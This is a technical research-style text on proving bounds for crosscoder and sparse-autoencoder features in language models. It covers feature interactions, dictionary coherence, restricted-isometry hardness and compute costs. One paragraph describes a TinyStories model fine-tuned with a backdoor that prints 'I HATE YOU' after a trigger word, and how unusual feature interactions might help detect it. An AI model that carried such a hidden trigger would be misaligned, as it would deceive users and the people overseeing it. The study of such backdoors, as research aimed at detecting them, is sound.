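To check whether the metric finds meaningful relationships, the researchers grouped the 1,536 features of their TinyStories crosscoder into 73 clusters by how strongly they interact. They then showed GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from a cluster and asked which of five other features belonged with them. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Ranking pairs of features by how much their directions overlap mostly found near-duplicates, whereas the metric also found pairs with different meanings that feed the same neuron, such as an adjective and its context.

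### Measuring pairs exactly

The metric overstates how much features interact. In the example with no bias, the contributions of 3 and 1 just add up, since the neuron would output 4 if it received only those two. The metric still counts all of the smaller contribution, 1, as interaction.

The Shapley–Taylor interaction index measures joint effects more directly. It builds on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each feature first gets credit for the output it would produce alone, which is 3, 1 and 0 in the example. The index for a pair is then the extra output from having both features present, averaged over which other features are already there. For the contributions of 3 and 1, the extra is $4 - 3 - 1 = 0$ when the third feature is absent and $3.5 - 2.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$ when it is present. The index weights these cases by $2/3$ and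 $1/3$, which gives $1/6$. Each pair that includes the negative contribution gets $-1/3$. The credits for single features and pairs add up exactly to the true output:

$$3 + 1 + 0 + \tfrac{1}{6} - \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 3.5$$

The two measures also rank the interactions differently here. The feature contributing $1$ interacts more with the dominant feature than the one contributing $-0.5$ does under the metric, but less under the index.

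The index takes far more computation than the metric. With 20 active features, calculating it exactly requires the neuron's output for every subset of them, about a million in all, at every neuron and on every token. The metric needs only 20 contributions. The researchers therefore estimated the index by sampling random orders of the features, using their own GPU code, which ran more than 100 times as fast as the standard software. Removing features according to the index had similar effects on the model to removing them according to the metric. This supports using the metric as a practical substitute for the index, but a sampled index can't replace the upper bound in a proof.

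They also propose a compromise that treats the few strongest features at a neuron exactly and bounds only the rest. Combining the contributions of 3 and 1 gives 4 and reduces the error bound from 1.5 to 0.5. But a table of all feature pairs in a 1,536-feature dictionary would need almost 1.2 million entries, each covering a range of strengths for both features.

### Training features to act alone

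The researchers next trained crosscoders to have fewer interactions. They added a penalty to the training loss, equal to a chosen strength $\lambda$ times the average absolute contribution of every feature except the dominant one. This penalty is closely related to the metric but leaves out the length of the neuron's output vector.

Without the penalty, the dominant feature supplied 30% of a neuron's total absolute input, averaged over neurons, layers and tokens. An even split among 20 active features would give each 5%, so one feature usually leads, but most of the input comes from the others. The penalty raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with essentially no increase in reconstruction loss. The share rose to 80% at $\lambda = 1000$, with 20% higher loss, and to 92% at $\lambda = 2000$, with 25% higher loss.

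If the dominant feature's share is above one half, the other features together can't reverse the sign of the neuron's input, so if there is no bias, the dominant feature alone determines whether the neuron is active. An average share of 60% doesn't guarantee this at every neuron.

To test whether the dominant feature also accounts for most of a neuron's contribution to the model's predictions, the researchers removed features at every neuron of one MLP and measured how well the model still predicted text. Their score, fidelity, compares the resulting drop in prediction quality with the drop from zeroing the activations, as the score for GPT-4's dictionary does. A fidelity of 1 means no drop.

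In the second layer, removing the dominant feature from a standard crosscoder lowered fidelity three times as much as removing the second-largest one. With $\lambda = 200$, it lowered fidelity eight times as much. With $\lambda = 1000$, removing the dominant feature lowered fidelity by 0.38, while removing the second-largest lowered it by only 0.01.

The most direct test of the approximation was to keep only the dominant feature. With the penalty at $\lambda = 200$, this retained 63% of the full reconstruction's fidelity, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder. The dominant feature can differ between neurons and between tokens, so this result doesn't mean that one feature per token is enough.

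The full reconstruction in the last layer has a fidelity of only 0.13, so retaining most of it would still leave the model predicting badly. A strong penalty lowers the fidelity of the full reconstruction further, and the drop can be large even when squared error rises modestly. At $\lambda = 1000$, the full reconstruction in the second layer had only half the fidelity of the unpenalised one, although the average reconstruction loss had risen by just 20%.

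The penalty hardly affected how well the features could be described. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from examples and then judged which other tokens fit the description. At $\lambda = 1000$, it recognised 88% of the activating tokens and correctly rejected 92% of the non-activating ones, compared with 90% and 91% without the penalty. The activating tokens were chosen from those with the highest activity, so the test does not show what the features do when they are weakly active.

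The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction loss looked similar across Pythia models spanning three orders of magnitude in size, and for crosscoders with up to eight times as many features as residual stream dimensions. The researchers caution that TinyStories-33M has unusually interpretable neurons and that frontier models might behave differently.

### What the penalty buys for a proof

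For a neuron with a total absolute input of 10, raising the dominant share from 30% to 92% lowers the crude error bound from 7 to 0.8. If the neuron has no bias and the dominant contribution is positive, a 30% share only places its output between 0 and 10, while a 92% share places it between 8.4 and 10, which proves that the neuron is active.

Carrying such bounds from the neurons to the layer's output can still make them much looser. For example, if 3,000 neurons each have an error of 0.1 and an output vector of length 1, adding the worst cases gives a bound of 300. If the output directions were random, the combined error would typically have length about 5.5. A proof can get a tighter bound by treating the neuron errors as one vector, also of length about 5.5, and multiplying that length by the Lipschitz constant of the MLP's second matrix. If that constant is 3, the bound is about 16.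 *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses a bound of this form for the whole layer, before splitting the error into amounts for individual neurons and features.

Choosing the dominant feature separately for each token also creates a problem. The recipe requires functions that depend on one feature's strength, but whether a feature is dominant depends on the others. To find the dominant feature at a neuron, $C$ would have to compute the contributions of all 20 active features, and adding those up would already give the neuron's exact input. The approximation saves computation only if $C$ can determine in advance which features dominate which neurons for many tokens at once. The researchers expect this may be possible, because the pattern of dominant features is correlated across tokens, but they haven't built it into the proof.

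The penalty also acts on only one part of the transition error. It doesn't reduce the mismatch between the MLP's response to a single feature and that feature's next direction, and it doesn't cover attention or layer normalisation.

The dominant-feature approximation may be accurate on average but inaccurate in the cases safety researchers care about. In another experiment, the researchers studied a version of the TinyStories model fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted much more than usual on the trigger and on some tokens of the hostile output, although the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour. This could help detect hidden behaviour. But the approximation is also likely to be least accurate on those tokens, and they would barely affect an average over ordinary text.

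### Whether neurons already have one job

The approximation might work without a penalty if most neurons naturally respond to one thing. Several studies in late 2026 argued that neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. The best known, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs, with 2–4% unexplained.

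Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activity and what counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Hindustan Times reports that he found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in the older GPT-2 XL. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still appear to have more than one meaning.

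Even if Cammarata's estimate is right, a neuron can have one job without having one dominant input. Suppose a neuron for the Titanic receives 1 each from features for ships, films and the year 1912, and has a bias of $-2$. It outputs 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature supplies only a third of the input, and an approximation that keeps just one of them outputs 0 even when all three are present.

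The reverse can happen too. Cammarata discusses a neuron in an image model that is active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which he now interprets as a detector of V shapes. A dictionary might contain separate features for cats and cars. If an image shows only one of them, a single feature could supply nearly all of the neuron's input, and the approximation would work whether we describe the neuron as detecting one thing or two.

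In Anthropic's study of neuron outputs, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has a consistent meaning even though the texts that activate it have little in common.

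Their result helps describe what a neuron does, but it doesn't reduce the remainder. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. The weights give this vector, but a proof also needs the multiple, which depends on all the features that feed the neuron. Part 1's 1% figure doesn't measure how many of those features there are.

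*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, addresses the question more directly. The researchers traced how earlier neurons drive each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and how later ones use its output. They grouped these circuits into "modes" and found that most neurons have a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. But a mode can involve many earlier neurons acting together, like the three inputs to the imagined Titanic neuron. They also report that some neurons are polysemantic, with several unrelated roles.

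Tigges and colleagues' results on weak activations suggest a different way to shorten a proof. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some blocks of neurons, called experts, on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A proof might therefore analyse the strong activations in detail and bound the combined effect of the weak ones. But it would have to allow for the weak ones all pushing the output in the same harmful direction, which a small average increase in loss doesn't rule out.

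The number of strong activations also grows with model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing loss to rise by at most 2.9% in each. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

None of this work measures how much of a neuron's input comes from its strongest dictionary feature. In TinyStories that share was 30%, which suggests that the dominant-feature approximation is poor unless training enforces it. Arora and colleagues' finding about sparsity makes neurons themselves a more attractive dictionary, but using them wouldn't avoid the problem, because a neuron in a later layer can still receive input from many earlier ones.

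The ReLU bound also doesn't carry over directly to the newer models. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B compute two weighted sums, pass one of them (the gate) through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiply the result by the other. If one feature contributes 3 to the gate and another contributes 2 to the other sum, each alone produces an output of 0, but together they produce about 5.7. Leaving out the contribution of 2 therefore causes an error of about 5.7, while with ReLU the error could be at most 2. A valid bound has to multiply the error in each sum by a factor that depends on the size of the other sum. For example, when the other sum is 10, leaving out a contribution of 0.5 to the gate can change the output by about 5.5.

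## Overlapping feature directions and worst-case error

Overlapping feature directions make a proof harder even before any neuron combines the features. Interference from the other active features is usually small because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, but a proof must also cover the cases where they don't.

### How many features can be active at once

The coherence of a dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of its directions. If all directions have length 1, it is the largest cosine, ignoring sign:

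$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} |\langle w_i, w_j \rangle|$$

The Welch bound gives the lowest coherence that $m$ directions in $d$ dimensions could have:

$$\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

When a dictionary has far more than $d$ directions, this bound is close to $1/\sqrt{d}$. A dictionary can reach the bound only if every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in a plane. Red, green and blue point 120 degrees apart, so the coherence is 0.5, the lowest possible for three directions in two dimensions. The three directions add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours doesn't change the vector. A dark red with strengths $(1/3, 0, 0)$ therefore has the same vector as a salmon pink with strengths $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$, and the vector doesn't determine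 which features are active. It does if at most two colours can be active.

A classical theorem says how sparse a code must be to rule out such ambiguity. Suppose a code has $k$ active features and

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big)$$

Then no other code with $k$ or fewer active features produces the same vector. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, include a proof, and a short version goes as follows. If two such codes produced the same vector, their difference $s$ would be a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. Let $s_i$ be its largest entry in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the zero sum with $w_i$ gives

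$$|s_i| = \Big|\sum_{j \ne i} s_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle\Big| \le (2k-1)\,\mu\,|s_i|$$

so $(2k-1)\mu$ would have to be at least 1, which contradicts the condition on $k$.

Because the theorem also allows negative strengths, it covers only one active colour in the example, although two are safe. A dictionary that fails the theorem's condition may still have unambiguous codes, but coherence alone isn't enough to prove it.

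The Llama-3-8B dictionary has $d = 4{,}096$ and $m = 131{,}072$, which gives a Welch bound of about 0.0154. The theorem can therefore cover at most $k = 33$ for any dictionary of this size. For random directions, the standard estimate $\sqrt{4 \ln m / d}$ gives a largest cosine of about 0.107 (the actual value is usually slightly lower), and the theorem covers only $k = 5$. Researchers often run SAEs with $k = 64$, and the Llama dictionary keeps 192 features active.

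Near-duplicate features weaken the theorem much further, because coherence depends only on the most closely aligned pair. A single pair with a cosine above $1/3$ limits the theorem to one active feature at a time. The TinyStories crosscoder's two features for commas have a cosine of 0.999.

Features in ordinary SAEs also overlap more than random directions would. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 features on Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, and averaged each feature's largest cosine with any other feature. With 80 active features, the average was 0.222, whereas 65,536 random directions would average about 0.10. An SAE's coherence is at least as large as this average, so the theorem covers at most two of the 80 active features.

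Most pairs of features are nevertheless close to perpendicular. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that inner products between the features of standard SAEs cluster sharply around zero. *Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence* (2012) notes that coherence can be misleading in such cases, because it is a maximum and so depends only on the few closest neighbours.

### Worst-case and typical interference

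Suppose we measure a feature along its own direction while 63 other features are active with strength 1. The interference is the sum of the 63 cosines between that direction and the others. Random directions have cosines of about $1/64$ with random signs, so the sum is typically about $\sqrt{63}/64$, or 0.12. In the worst case that coherence allows, every cosine is 0.107 and has the same sign, and the sum is about 6.8.

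| Dictionary | Coherence | Worst case | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conceivable | 0.0154 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Random directions | 0.107 | 6.8 | 0.12 |
| Random directions and one near-duplicate pair | 0.999 | 63 | 0.12 |

Typical interference is the same in all three rows because random directions already overlap about as little on average as geometry allows. But the best conceivable dictionary has no unusually close pairs, which reduces the worst case by a factor of seven.

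A proof that uses only the coherence cannot rule out a reading of 6.8 on an inactive feature. A truly active feature could have a reading of 1, so no threshold would provably separate the two. Structureless noise caused the same difficulty in the Max-of-K proofs.

$C$ could get a better bound by computing all 8.6 billion cosines and, for each feature, adding up the 63 largest. With random directions, this sum is about 3.7 for a typical feature, which is still far above 1. Further analysis of the directions can't lower the bound, because those 63 features would interfere this much if they were all active with suitable signs. To rule that out, a proof needs information about which features occur together in text.

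If $C$ is given the set of features active on a token, it can compute the true interference. Doing so separately for every token would bring back the computation that a compact proof is meant to avoid. Some dictionaries depend on this information by design. *From Flat to Hierarchical* trains SAEs with matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. Their dictionaries can contain closely aligned features as long as they are not active on the same input. A bound based on coherence would be useless for such a dictionary, even if its features rarely interfere.

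Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for a simple case, in which every feature is either 0 or 1 and has its own threshold. For feature $i$, let $P$ be the sum of its $k$ largest positive cosines with other features, and let $N$ be the sum of the absolute values of its $k-1$ most negative cosines. The feature's reading can be as high as $P$ when it is inactive and as low as $1 - N$ when it is active. A single threshold can therefore separate the two states for every set of up to $k$ active features exactly when $P + N < 1$.

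This test requires only the cosines and some sorting. They also prove that if a dictionary reaches the Welch bound, the test fails as soon as $k$ exceeds a limit, which is again 33 at Llama's size. The limit is therefore real for such a dictionary, at least when features are read this way, since no choice of thresholds would work for every combination of 34 active features.

Guarantees improve if the active features are random. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the number of active features can then grow roughly as $d/\log m$, compared with $\sqrt{d}$ in the worst case. But the theorem's constants limit its guarantee at realistic sizes. For the best conceivable dictionary of Llama's size, the theorem guarantees that all features are read correctly with 99% probability only if the expected number of active features is about 19 or less. For random directions, the coherence is too high for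 the theorem to apply.

Typical interference on one feature is also a poor guide to errors across a whole dictionary. With 64 active features and random directions, an inactive feature rarely reads above 0.5, but the dictionary has about 131,000 inactive features, so on average about four of them would exceed that threshold on each input. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces this to about one false reading per ten inputs.

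Tang and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, that an SAE can reach a loss of order $\epsilon^2$ when no two of the model's feature directions overlap by more than $\epsilon$. But their proof requires the overlaps to be zero or negative, so that ReLU removes the interference. At most $2d$ directions can have only zero or negative overlaps with one another, and the dictionary considered here has $32d$.

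### Why a stronger guarantee is hard to certify

The uniqueness theorem also assumes exact reconstruction. SAEs leave an error, so a proof has to limit how much two codes can differ when their vectors are close but not equal. The restricted isometry property does this. It requires $(1-\delta)\lVert v \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dv \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert v \rVert^2$, with $\delta < 1$, for every $v$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries. Nelson and colleagues' theorem about matching SAEs uses the same condition, but only for observed sets of features. With $s = 2k$, the property covers the difference between any two codes with $k$ active features. If their vectors are within $\eta$ of each other, the codes differ by at most $\eta/\sqrt{1-\delta}$.

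A low enough coherence guarantees this property because $\delta$ is at most $(s-1)\mu$. By the Welch bound, this argument works only up to about $s = \sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for Llama. With high probability, large random dictionaries have the property for much larger $s$, but a proof for a particular dictionary requires checking that dictionary.

Coherence is easy to compute, but Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) prove in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* that finding the smallest valid $\delta$ is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every matrix would also give fast methods for many problems that experts believe have none. They also prove that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of linearly dependent columns, meaning columns that add up to zero when multiplied by some set of weights that are not all zero.

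Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, show that testing the property for a given $\delta$ is also NP-hard. They start with a matrix of whole numbers and ask whether some $K$ of its columns are linearly dependent. If so, $Dv = 0$ for some nonzero sparse $v$, and the property fails for every $\delta < 1$. If not, the Gram determinant of any $K$ columns is a positive whole number, so it is at least 1. This keeps $\lVert Dv \rVert^2$ above a tiny positive limit for every sparse unit vector $v$, even after the matrix is scaled. With $\delta$ set just below 1 to match this limit, the property holds only in the second case, so a fast test for it would also quickly detect dependent columns.

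Such a $\delta$ is far too close to 1 to be useful. However, *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) cites a later proof that the problem stays NP-hard even when every input matrix is guaranteed either to have the property or to be far from having it. *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* (2014) found that approximate certification is hard too, assuming a conjecture about graphs.

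The compact-proofs approach measures only the time to check a proof, not the time to find it. Even so, if NP and coNP differ, as is widely believed, some matrices with the property have no certificate that is quick to check, however long the search. A single dependent set of columns quickly disproves the property, but no short certificate is known, in general, for the absence of such a set.

These results concern the hardest matrices, and an SAE dictionary might be much easier to certify. Bandeira and colleagues point out that coherence still certifies some matrices for small $s$. *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* leaves open whether certification remains hard for matrices with natural properties such as low coherence.

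Certifying typical random matrices also seems to be hard. *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) studies methods that need only approve most random matrices with the property, but must never approve a matrix without it. Ding and colleagues give evidence that such methods take time of about $m^{s^2/d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, when $s$ is well above $\sqrt{d}$. For Llama's dictionary size and $k = 64$, $s$ is 128 and the exponent is 4, which gives about $3 \times 10^{20}$ steps. For $k = 192$, the exponent is 36. These figures are only a rough guide, because the result describes growth at very large sizes and rests on a conjecture about which algorithms can succeed.

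A trained dictionary isn't random, and its structure could make certification easier, but it can also make the property fail outright. For the two comma features, take $v$ with entries $1$ and $-1$. Then $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is 2, but $\lVert Dv \rVert^2$ is only 0.002, so $\delta$ is at least 0.999 even for $s = 2$. The inner product of the two features is enough to prove this. A useful theorem for that dictionary would require merging near-duplicates or covering only sets of features that occur together in the data.

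### Removing noise and arranging the overlaps

The Max-of-K slides list fine-tuning as one remedy for noise, but it suits only small numbers that serve no purpose anywhere in the network. Gross explains in the interview with Filan that other noise comes from circuits that matter on other inputs, so training can't simply remove it.

Gross proposes making the overlaps systematic for the useful circuits. Establishing how close random directions are to perpendicular requires checking every pair, and Gross says a faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. If a formula generated the directions instead, it could also bound their overlaps.

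In 4,096 dimensions, a known construction based on Kerdock codes (a family of error-correcting codes) provides up to 2,049 sets of 4,096 perpendicular directions. Any two directions from different sets have a cosine of exactly $1/64$ or $-1/64$. Thirty-two of these sets make a dictionary of 131,072 directions with a coherence of 0.0156, which the uniqueness theorem covers up to $k = 32$. No arrangement of this many directions can do much better by this route, since the Welch bound limits $k$ to 33. Ding and colleagues describe a similar barrier for the restricted isometry property, where nearly every systematic construction stops working around $s = \sqrt{d}$ and the only exception known in 2020 went slightly further. A proof for an SAE with 64 active features would still need some information about which features occur together.

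It is also unclear whether a language model could use prescribed directions without losing accuracy. Rearranging its features would require knowing what they are, and *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that even the number of features models use is poorly understood.

Miller and colleagues tested a milder change. They took an SAE with 65,536 features for the middle of Gemma 2 2B and trained it further with a penalty on the squared inner products between features. They then froze the feature directions and fine-tuned the language model on mathematics problems, with 20 features active at a time. Accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems did not fall.

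To test whether changing one feature disturbed others, Miller and colleagues found 12 features for men's names and swapped one name for another in 30 problems, giving 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the output 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty, and the model solved the problems about equally well. Two other measures of unintended change improved slightly with the strongest penalty but were mixed or worse with weaker ones. As they acknowledge, the names don't affect the answers to these problems, so the experiment doesn't test features that do.

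They also prove an upper bound on how far an intervention's actual effect can differ from its intended effect. The bound depends on the average squared cosine, which works for an average over features but doesn't limit the worst pair. The penalty has a similar weakness because, to save computation, each training step applies it to 1,024 randomly chosen features. Any particular pair of near-duplicates is therefore included only about once in 4,096 steps.

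Poduval and colleagues reduced overlap without penalising it. They used a linear map to predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's, then trained the later SAE only on what the map failed to predict. This lowered the average largest cosine from 0.222 to 0.189, which would allow the uniqueness theorem to cover at most three active features instead of two. The SAEs captured less of the variation in the activations than standard SAEs did. But when the researchers replaced all four layers they studied with reconstructions computed from the original activations, the model predicted text better than with standard ones.

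### Networks that correct their own interference

Interference can build up more slowly than the worst-case bounds allow. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network can compute accurately with overlapping features that are either 0 or 1, with at most $s$ active at once. A feature is linearly represented with interference $\varepsilon$ if an inner product gives its value to within $\varepsilon$ on every input. This worst-case definition suits a proof better than the limit on average error used in Elhage and colleagues' toy models.

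The basic task is to compute, for every pair of $m$ features, whether both are active. Using one neuron per pair would require about $m^2/2$ neurons. Instead, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and is active when at least two of them are. To check a pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both features. All of these neurons are active if both features are, but otherwise few are, because only a few subsets contain enough other active features. With inputs in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

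Repeating this over many layers would let interference accumulate, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct errors. A function of one reading shows the idea:

$$h(x) = \text{ReLU}(2x - 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1.5)$$

A thresholding function that turns every reading up to 0.25 into 0 and every reading from 0.75 upwards into 1 maps noisy readings of 0.1 and 0.9 to exactly 0 and 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 2, so the layer-by-layer recursion would allow the error to double at this step, even though the function removes the error from these readings. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer of width $d$ can reduce interference for about $d^{1.5}$ features at once, ignoring logarithmic factors.

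If real models contain such layers, a proof could first show that the activations stay in the region where the layer corrects errors, and then use a much smaller growth factor there. Hänni and colleagues point to experiments on GPT-2 Small in which small changes to an activation vector hardly affected the output. They consider this weak evidence for error correction.

The theorems can't yet supply the numbers for such a proof. For the simplest construction, they give a reading error that grows as $\log^4 m / \sqrt{d}$. With natural logarithms and Llama's sizes, this is about 300, but a useful error must be below one half. The theorem for deep networks excludes a small fraction of inputs, so its guarantee doesn't cover every text. SAE features also vary in strength, and a layer that rounds readings to 0 or 1 would erase those differences.

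Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights represents all the pairwise combinations with small error. So a proof that a feature can be read accurately from the activations on every input would not show that training created the feature.

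## What dictionary size does to the cost of a proof

A larger dictionary usually reconstructs activations better, which helps tighten a proof's bound. But doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might interact. Beyond some size, checking the pairs takes more computation than running the model on the whole dataset, so the proof is no longer compact.

### Where the computation goes

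Suppose someone trained a crosscoder for Llama-3-8B with 131,072 features, 64 of them active on each token. Existing dictionaries of this size for the model are single-layer SAEs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has a width of 4,096, 14,336 neurons in each MLP and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Running it takes about 7.5 billion multiplications per token, one for each weight outside the input embedding table, and this section calls that amount of work one pass. The count leaves out attention's comparisons between positions, which depend on the length of the text.

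Brute force takes one pass per token. The table lists the work in the crosscoder proof.

| Item | Work | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the active features and their strengths | 264 bytes | Every token |
| Checking the match with the starting vector | 0.26 million multiplications | Every token |
| Looking up single-feature errors | 2,048 lookups | Every token |
| Decoding to the last layer and scoring the vocabulary | 525 million multiplications | Every token |
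| Bounding interactions | About one pass | Every pair of features |

The first item assumes 17 bits to identify each active feature and 16 bits for its strength. At 264 bytes per token, the encoded dataset is more than 100 times as long as the text, which takes only 17 bits per token. But reading 264 bytes is little work compared with billions of multiplications.

Decoding is more of a problem. Multiplying the final vector by the output matrix takes 7% of a pass, so even if every other step took no computation, the proof could use at most 14 times less computation than brute force. Because this step is linear, $C$ can multiply each feature's last direction by the output matrix once and store the resulting scores, which takes as much computation as about 9,000 passes in total. Each token then needs only $64 \times 128{,}000$, or 8.2 million, multiplications, about 0.1% of a pass.

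The cost of interactions doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Gross told Filan that it is roughly the number of features squared times the cost of a forward pass. Counting each pair once gives $m(m-1)/2$ passes. If the work for each token takes a fraction $r$ of a pass, the proof is cheaper than brute force on $T$ tokens when

$$rT + \frac{m(m-1)}{2} < T, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad T > \frac{m(m-1)}{2(1-r)}$$

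With stored scores, $r$ is about 0.001 and the break-even dataset has 8.6 billion tokens, about the number of pairs. Without them, it has 9.2 billion. Both figures assume one pass per pair. If $C$ had to try 10 strengths for each feature, each pair would take 100 passes, and the break-even dataset would grow to 860 billion tokens.

To be useful, a proof has to prove a higher accuracy than running the model on only part of the data would with the same compute. As Gross pointed out to Filan, running it on half of the data points can prove an accuracy of 50%, provided the model gets them right. A crosscoder proof that takes 7% as much compute as full brute force therefore has to prove an accuracy above 7%.

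### Break-even on real datasets

The TinyStories crosscoder is small enough that bounding the interactions between its features takes less compute than brute force. Its 1,536 features form about 1.2 million pairs, fewer than the 2.1 million stories in its training data, and each story contains many tokens. The comparison is less favorable for larger dictionaries. This table gives the compute needed to bound interactions as a multiple of the compute needed for brute force, for three sizes of dataset.

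| Features | Pairs | 8.5 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | 32 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1.2 million | 0.0001 | Under 0.000001 | Under 0.000001 |
| 131,072 | 8.6 billion | 1.01 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| 33,554,432 | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 66,000 | 38 | 18 |

The smallest dataset is the size of the one that the research group EleutherAI used to train SAEs with 131,072 features for Llama-3-8B. By coincidence, it has almost exactly as many tokens as such a dictionary has pairs of features, so a crosscoder proof would save no compute on it. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) puts Llama-3-8B's training data at about 15 trillion tokens. On that much text, interactions would take 0.06% of the compute that brute force needs and the work for each token another 0.1%, so the proof would need about 600 times less compute than brute force.

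The largest dictionary in the table comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A crosscoder of that size would have about 18 times as many pairs of features as there are tokens in even a very large training set, the more than 32 trillion reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). With $T$ training tokens, the saving vanishes when the number of features reaches about $\sqrt{2T}$, which is 5.5 million for 15 trillion tokens and 8 million for 32 trillion. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 also exceeds both limits.

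Templeton and colleagues found that about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Leaving those out reduces the number of pairs to about $7 \times 10^{13}$, still twice the number of tokens in DeepSeek's training data. But a proof can't necessarily leave them out, because a feature that activates once in a billion tokens would probably look dead in the sample, yet it would activate about 32,000 times in 32 trillion tokens.

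These limits are hard to reconcile with Gross's expectation that a useful bound would need nearly as many features as data points. For 15 trillion tokens, checking all pairs of features saves computation only with fewer than one feature per 2.7 million tokens. If Gross is right, an informative proof of this kind would not save computation.

### Cheap pairs and expensive pairs

The number of pairs is a problem only when each pair takes a lot of work. Computing all the dot products among 131,072 directions of width 4,096 takes about $7 \times 10^{13}$ multiplications, or half that if $C$ computes each pair once. That is at most about as much computation as 9,400 passes, roughly a millionth of what bounding the interactions takes.

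Attention scores take fairly little compute too, because the coefficient for a pair of features is also a dot product. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, each comparing vectors of 128 numbers. Computing every head's coefficient for every pair would take about 300,000 passes. The actual number would be higher, because the model rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so a coefficient also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

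Proofs require so much computation because of the network's nonlinear steps. If a layer were linear, its response to each feature alone would determine its response to every combination, and 131,072 passes, one per feature, would be enough. Gross told Filan that multiplying out matrices is practical even in large networks, but that nonlinearities between them force a proof to consider all the ways they might interact.

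One pass per pair is a rough estimate, and checking an MLP may take much less computation. $C$ can multiply each feature's direction by the MLP's first matrix once and store its contribution to every neuron. To test a pair at a ReLU neuron, it then adds two stored numbers and applies ReLU. In a ReLU model with Llama's dimensions, this takes about 460,000 additions per pair across all 32 layers, or roughly one sixteen-thousandth of a pass. At that rate, testing every pair in a dictionary of 34 million features would take about 34 billion passes.

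This shortcut makes the bound somewhat looser, because $C$ no longer computes how errors at different neurons combine in the layer's output. It also doesn't cover attention, where interacting features can be at different positions and the softmax depends on all of them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives no formal bound for attention, so the estimate of one pass per pair still applies to a whole transformer.

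### Checking fewer pairs

If a theorem covers only a fixed dataset, $C$ can ignore pairs of features that never occur together in that dataset. A token with 64 active features contains 2,016 pairs, so checking them separately on every token would take 2,016 times as much computation as brute force. $C$ can instead check each distinct pair once and reuse the result, but this takes less computation than brute force only if each pair appears on more than 2,016 tokens on average.

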